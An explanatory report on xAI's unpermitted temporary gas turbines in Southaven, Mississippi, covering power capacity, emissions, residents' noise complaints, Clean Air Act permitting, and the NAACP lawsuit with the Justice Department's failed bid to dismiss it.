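Gaffney put the plant's capacity in July at about 1,775 MW. That figure does not include the new turbines, since the ratings of the 69 temporary turbines alone add up to 1,776 MW. The company expected the temporary turbines to produce about 1,700 MW at 59 degrees Fahrenheit and 60 percent humidity, and gas turbines produce less on hot days.

Once the temporary turbines are gone, Stanton Road will have 1.2 GW of permanent capacity, about a third less than it had in July. This is roughly enough for Tulane Road and MACROHARDRR, which need between 1.1 and 1.3 GW with cooling, based on Epoch AI's estimates, but it leaves almost nothing for Minihard, Gun Range and Spam. If all five buildings were full, they would need between 2.7 and 3.1 GW, at least 1.5 GW more than the permanent turbines can produce.

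xAI could run short of power early in 2027. On January 1, it may still have 1.2 GW of temporary capacity, and a complete permanent plant would bring the total to 2.4 GW, which is not enough to run all five buildings at full load. Musk's dates for Gun Range and Spam are therefore plausible only if the buildings open partly filled or draw on another source of power.

Grid power could help, but even the full 1.1 GW that xAI discussed with the Memphis utility would still leave a gap if all five buildings were full. xAI seems more likely to add more gas turbines. SpaceX's share-sale filing disclosed nearly $3 billion of turbine purchases for its AI data centers, according to Gizmodo, though some of that money may be for the 41 turbines already approved. Musk also recently spent about $1 billion on a company with one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines, Pallone wrote. The July order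 bars additional mobile turbines only at Stanton Road, so xAI could try the same approach on another property.

Demand for power is unlikely to ease. SpaceX's total computing capacity more than tripled in the year to June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Musk predicted that it would reach as much as 10 GW by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Those figures cover every site, but most of the growth so far has been at the border cluster.

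### What comes out of the stacks

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form smog and fine particles. Formaldehyde can cause cancer. Nobody has published measurements of how much of these pollutants the whole temporary fleet releases, and Rozier wrote in May that without permits the state had no way to measure the emissions. The large numbers in the dispute are potential emissions, the amounts the turbines would release if they ran at full capacity all year.

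Pallone put the potential yearly emissions of the 60 turbines on site in June at about 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, more than 7,000 tons of carbon monoxide, hundreds of tons of particles and over 40 tons of formaldehyde. The figures come from an exhibit in the NAACP's lawsuit. In its February notice, the NAACP estimated emissions from the 27 turbines then on site by combining the consultant's emission rates with manufacturers' specifications for nitrogen oxides, and by using a standard US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) emission factor for formaldehyde. It warned that actual rates could be higher, partly because some of the turbines are older models. But actual yearly totals could be well below the potential, because turbines are idle some of the time, as half of them may have been during the October flight.

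Pallone also cited an analysis that ranks the plant as the largest source of nitrogen oxides in Mississippi, Tennessee and Arkansas. The ranking would be unfair if it compared this plant's potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions. Even so, the plant is a very large source because it can release thousands of tons a year.

The permanent turbines should pollute much less for their capacity than the temporary ones. In its application, xAI put their emissions at a total of just over 1,300 tons of pollutants a year, plus 6 million tons of greenhouse gases, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. Pallone's figures for the temporary turbines, which have only about a fifth more capacity, add up to more than 12,000 tons. If the two totals cover the same pollutants, the switch would cut potential emissions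 by roughly 90 percent. However, xAI can run both sets together until July 2027.

MDEQ's main assurance about health is for the permanent plant. The agency used modeling to conclude that emissions would stay within state and federal standards, according to Stribling's *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*. Jaricus Whitlock, the agency's air chief, told the Permit Board that "not a single person" nearby would face unhealthy levels of pollution and that the EPA agreed, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. The NAACP had objected that the draft permit left out the temporary turbines, so residents could not judge the effect of the whole site. That objection is sound as long as the temporary and permanent turbines are both running.

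MDEQ has been more cautious about the temporary turbines. In its 2025 letter, it "implored" xAI to keep nitrogen oxides and fine particles low, citing existing air quality problems in DeSoto County. MDEQ spokesperson Jan Schaefer later told Rozier that all the temporary turbines had technology to reduce emissions.

Under the July order, xAI had to start testing the 14 SMT-130s within 60 days for carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and volatile organic compounds, so the first results should have reached MDEQ by about the end of October. The order requires no tests of the 55 turbines with weaker controls and none for fine particles, so even complete results would provide little information about most of the fleet's pollution.

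xAI says that "current monitoring" shows local air meeting or exceeding EPA standards, but its statement gives no readings and does not identify the monitors or pollutants. The NAACP points out that the Memphis area, including Southaven, is failing the federal standard for smog. Both could be true, because smog forms gradually and often downwind, while a monitor close to the plant might be measuring something else.

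### The noise in Colonial Hills

Accounts of the noise come mostly from nearby residents rather than decibel readings. Jason Haley, who can see the turbines from the backyard of a house in the Colonial Hills neighborhood, played the Permit Board a recording of the hum, the Tri-State Defender reported. Taylor Logsdon's children told Gaffney that the noise keeps them awake at night. Krystal Polk, who has asthma and owns a family home across the street from the plant, emptied the house and gave up plans to retire there, according to Floodlight.

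In November 2025, Mayor Darren Musselwhite said xAI had promised to fix any noise problem within days. Three months later, reporters could still clearly hear the hum near homes less than a mile away, according to Mississippi Today (2026). xAI built a $7 million sound wall, but Gaffney found that it did little to muffle the noise. The company says it is also paying for silencers and quieter turbines, and regularly changes how it runs the plant to reduce noise. It is hard to know how much the wall helped without noise readings from before and after it went up, but residents were still complaining in the summer of 2026.

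## Air permits, the state line and the federal lawsuit

xAI had no air permit for any of the temporary turbines at Stanton Road. Whether it needed one depends largely on whether a gas turbine on a trailer counts as mobile equipment. Mississippi's environmental regulator decided in 2025 that it did. A federal judge ruled in October 2026 that it did not, in a lawsuit that is still going on.

### What a large new source of pollution needs

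The Clean Air Act leaves most permitting to the states. Each state writes an implementation plan, and once EPA approves it, federal courts can enforce its rules. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source, meaning "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that may emit a regulated pollutant.

A plant like this one also needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit before construction if it has the potential to emit at least 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant. The applicant must use computer modeling to show that the plant will not push local air pollution past federal limits. The regulator must then set emission limits based on the "best available control technology", the greatest reduction it considers achievable after weighing cost and energy use. For gas turbines, that usually means selective catalytic reduction,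 which most of the temporary turbines lack. The 27 turbines described in the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) could emit nitrogen oxides at about seven times the 250-ton threshold.

PSD rules apply where the air officially meets federal standards. DeSoto County still has that status, although the NAACP cites several years of monitoring data in which ozone, the main ingredient of smog, exceeded those standards. Under Mississippi's plan, a new major source must first secure offsetting emissions cuts where measured pollution exceeds the standards, even if the area officially meets them. The NAACP believes xAI secured none.

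### Is a turbine on a trailer mobile?

Mississippi's plan exempts fifteen categories of equipment from construction permits, including "mobile sources", which the plan does not define. In its letter of July 29, 2025, MDEQ reasoned that each turbine was mobile because it "will remain affixed to a portable unit (i.e., a flatbed trailer)", and temporary because it would stay less than twelve months.

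The argument from temporary use is the weaker one. Neither xAI nor MDEQ cited a rule to support it, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The plan has no exemption for short stays, but it lets the Permit Board issue a single permit covering several locations to facilities that will be "located only temporarily at a site". That provision would make little sense if temporary plants needed no permit.

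The NAACP relies on EPA's regulations, which define a mobile source as a motor vehicle, a nonroad vehicle or a nonroad engine. The turbines do not carry or move anything, so they could only be nonroad engines. But an engine cannot be a nonroad engine if EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources apply to it. Those standards cover gas turbines above a certain size, and all of these turbines exceed it. Under the standards, a turbine is stationary if it is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", even if it sits on a vehicle. An installed SMT-130, one of the smaller models at the plant, is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas and power lines.

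MDEQ says that portable turbines are exempt under Mississippi's own rules and that each state decides which temporary turbines need permits. Its spokesperson, Jan Schaefer, told News From The States that "nothing in the new EPA rule changes that determination".

The rule Schaefer meant took effect on January 15, 2026, and gives xAI little support. In it, EPA wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, as stationary sources. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee quoted that passage in a letter to the agency. The rule also created a class of "stationary temporary" turbines with their own emission standards. According to a fact sheet from EPA (2026), a turbine that stays in place for more than 24 months loses that status for its whole period of operation.

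The rule exempts portable turbines that EPA regulates as nonroad engines. But Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that nobody can use the exemption until EPA adopts emission standards and certification requirements for such turbines. Trinity is the consultant that reported xAI's turbine counts to MDEQ. The law firm Clark Hill notes that if EPA eventually classifies turbines as mobile sources, they will no longer need PSD permits.

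MDEQ is right on the narrow point that performance standards limit emissions and do not themselves require a state to issue permits. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the change when it reported that the January rule now requires permits for portable turbines. The duty to get a permit comes from Mississippi's plan and the PSD program. The rule matters mainly because it confirms that EPA still treats turbines like these as stationary.

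### What the state line changes

Authority to issue an air permit depends on where the fuel burns, not on who uses the electricity. MDEQ therefore reviews applications for Stanton Road and Mississippi's Permit Board votes on them, even though much of the power goes to the Tulane Road data center, about a mile away in Tennessee. The Shelby County Health Department permits the turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis but has no authority over Stanton Road. EPA oversees both regulators.

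The pollution also crosses the state line. MZX Tech's own modeling for the permanent plant, which the NAACP cites, projected effects above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. Tennessee begins no more than about a mile from the plant, so those effects could easily extend well into Memphis. Significant impact levels are screening thresholds for permit reviews, and exceeding one does not mean the air is unhealthy.

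Memphis residents can take part in Mississippi's permit process but have little power over it. The state must open applications for major sources to public comment, and nothing in the rules the NAACP cites limits comments to Mississippians. Tennessee officials have no vote. Residents have a stronger position in federal court, where the right to sue depends on harm from the pollution, regardless of where a person lives. The NAACP has more than 2,500 members in Shelby County. In its complaint, it relied mainly on members who live within six miles of the plant, and Memphis residents at a similar distance could make the same argument.

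### How Shelby County handled Colossus 1

xAI had already run turbines without permits in Tennessee. By August 2024 it had 16 at Colossus 1, and by the end of March 2025 it had 35, with a total capacity of 421 MW. Tom's Hardware describes a county exemption that let turbines run without a permit if they moved within 364 days, almost the same limit that MDEQ later set.

Shelby County then issued a permit for a different set of 15 turbines, all SMT-130s. The permit required the best available controls and capped nitrogen oxide emissions at 87 tons a year. The NAACP and other opponents appealed to the county's air pollution board, which voted 6 to 1 in December 2025 to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online timeline.

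The same sequence occurred in Mississippi on a larger scale, with a temporary fleet of turbines operating without permits and then a permit for different turbines. According to the NAACP, Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, had told a public meeting that the company would be "copying and pasting" what it did at Colossus 1.

### Did xAI choose the looser regulator?

Critics can point to how easily xAI got its exemption in Mississippi, where MDEQ granted it in a two-paragraph letter four days after Mayo's email. By then xAI had faced months of opposition in Memphis.

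A simpler explanation is that xAI chose the site for its location. The company had acquired the Tulane Road property in March 2025 and needed power there quickly, and the old power station on Stanton Road was close by. Mayo's email already called the Stanton Road site "our property", so xAI bought the land before it had MDEQ's exemption in writing, although the agency may have given informal assurances earlier. Shelby County had also just let xAI run 35 turbines without permits, so the company had little reason to cross the state line to do the same.

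Mississippi's permit for the permanent plant is not clearly looser than Shelby County's permit for Colossus 1. Mississippi caps nitrogen oxides at 423 tons a year for 1,200 MW, or about 0.35 tons per megawatt. The Colossus 1 permit allows about 0.45 tons per megawatt if each SMT-130 turbine produces 13 MW, the rating the NAACP uses. The 27 temporary turbines could emit about 3.4 tons per megawatt, roughly ten times the permanent plant's limit.

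Location and speed explain xAI's choice of Southaven better than a search for weak rules does. Mississippi was, however, more permissive than Tennessee once xAI arrived, since the temporary fleet grew to 69 turbines, almost twice the number at Colossus 1.

### The permit for the 41 permanent turbines

MZX Tech applied for its PSD permit on August 22, 2025, three weeks after the first temporary turbines arrived, and submitted a revised application on January 14, 2026. MDEQ held a public hearing in Southaven on February 17, where nobody spoke in favor, according to *Primary documents*. The Permit Board approved the permit unanimously on March 10.

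Opponents objected to the haste as well as the pollution. The NAACP obtained emails between EPA and MDEQ staff that mention a "rush to get this permit finalized" and a "directive from my upper management". The NAACP (2026) accused MDEQ of violating its own policies and said the state had ignored calls to move the March 10 hearing, which fell on Mississippi's primary election day.

The temporary turbines still had no permit after the vote. The new permit covers entirely different makes and models, and under Mississippi's plan a later permit "does not release the permittee from liability" for building without one.

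The Permit Board, which had approved the permit, also heard the challenge to it. After an evidentiary hearing on November 9 and 10, the board upheld its decision, Ireland reported. No appeal had become public by early December.

### NAACP v. xAI

A citizen suit lets private parties enforce the Clean Air Act themselves. For most violations, they must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and EPA, so that the state or EPA can act instead. If either one sues and pursues the case diligently, the citizens cannot bring their own. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sent notice on February 13, 2026. Neither the state nor EPA sued, and on April 14 the two groups sued xAI and MZX Tech in the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi.

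The NAACP makes three claims about the 27 turbines:

- xAI built and ran them without the construction and operating permits that Mississippi requires.
- It built a major source of pollution without a PSD permit or the best available controls.
- It broke the federal rules for hazardous pollutants, because the turbines could emit about 19 tons of formaldehyde a year and the threshold for a major source is 10.

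The plaintiffs want the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, order better controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 per day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. For a single violation running from August 1, 2025 to early December 2026, the maximum would be about $61 million. Anthropic's contract for computing at the Colossus sites brings in that much every day and a half, so an order to shut down the turbines would threaten xAI much more than the penalties would.

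The NAACP asked for such an order on May 6. To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an order. The NAACP argued that money cannot make up for breathing polluted air. It also argued that replacing one set of temporary turbines with another would give xAI "perpetual exemptions on an installment plan".

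The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24. It is unclear whether the hearing took place, and no decision had become public by early December. xAI has agreed with MDEQ to shut down the last temporary turbines by July 2027, so the later an injunction comes, the less it could achieve. Penalties for past violations would still be possible after the shutdown.

### The Justice Department steps in

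On June 15 the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. This was the first time the United States had intervened in a citizen suit against a private defendant and argued that the court must dismiss it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*. A ruling on the request could affect cases beyond Southaven, because nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

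In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Department of Justice claimed the right to end the whole lawsuit over the NAACP's objection. It argued that the Clean Air Act allows the government to intervene in a citizen suit at any time, that a party that intervenes by right has the same status as an original party, and that a plaintiff can drop a case before the defendant files an answer, which xAI had not done. It added that Article II of the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and that a court should read the Act in a way that respects this.

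But Congress already lets governments block a citizen suit if they sue the polluter themselves. A right to dismiss any citizen suit would make that condition largely pointless, because the government could protect a polluter without enforcing anything.

The department's policy reasons mainly concerned national security. Cameron Stanley, the chief AI officer of the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department), declared that Grok was one of three leading models suitable for critical work on classified networks. He credited it with helping US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and warned that limits on energy or reserve computing would severely affect military tools. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reports that Governor Reeves also wrote to the court in support of xAI.

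The military may well depend on Grok, but that does not show it depends on these turbines. The passages the department quotes from Stanley's declaration do not connect the military's version of Grok to any Southaven building. By June xAI was renting a large share of the cluster to Anthropic, so if power ran short, xAI could probably protect its military work by cutting back elsewhere. The department argued that the court should not review its reasons at all.

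EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin joined the motion in July. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that this corrected an apparent mistake in the original filing. EPA has helped xAI in court without changing its position that portable turbines count as stationary, because the government's motion is about who may enforce the law, not whether the turbines needed permits.

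### Judge Brown's October rulings

By September Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the motion, and the government treated the delay as a refusal. On September 18 it appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, which declined to pause the case. Brown later called the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

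On October 19 Brown allowed the government to join the case but refused to let it end the lawsuit. The Act grants a right to intervene, but Brown found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of it that would allow unilateral dismissal, as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). She also did not share the government's constitutional doubts, so she had no reason to adopt a strained reading of the Act to avoid them.

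Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. The government responded with a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). The claim asks Brown to decide, in a different form, the question she had just answered. She seems unlikely to change her mind, but a ruling could give the government another way to reach the Fifth Circuit. No decision on the claim had become public by early December.

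xAI had filed its own motion to dismiss in June, and Brown denied it on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces her main conclusions. The NAACP has the right to sue under the Act, the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, and citizen suits are constitutional. On the last point Brown reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own name and seek penalties that redress harm to themselves. They are therefore "not exercising the federal government's executive power", even though the Treasury collects the money.

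xAI had also argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter. Brown agreed that the agency had "fairly notified" the company of its view but held that the view did not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She applied the federal definitions that Mississippi's plan adopts, much as the NAACP had urged.

Neither October ruling decides whether xAI broke the law. At this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs' claims could succeed if the facts they allege are true, and the NAACP still has to prove those facts, including how much the turbines could emit. But the ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main legal defense unless a higher court reverses it. MDEQ's letter may still help the company argue for lower penalties, since the regulator had told xAI in writing that it needed no permit.
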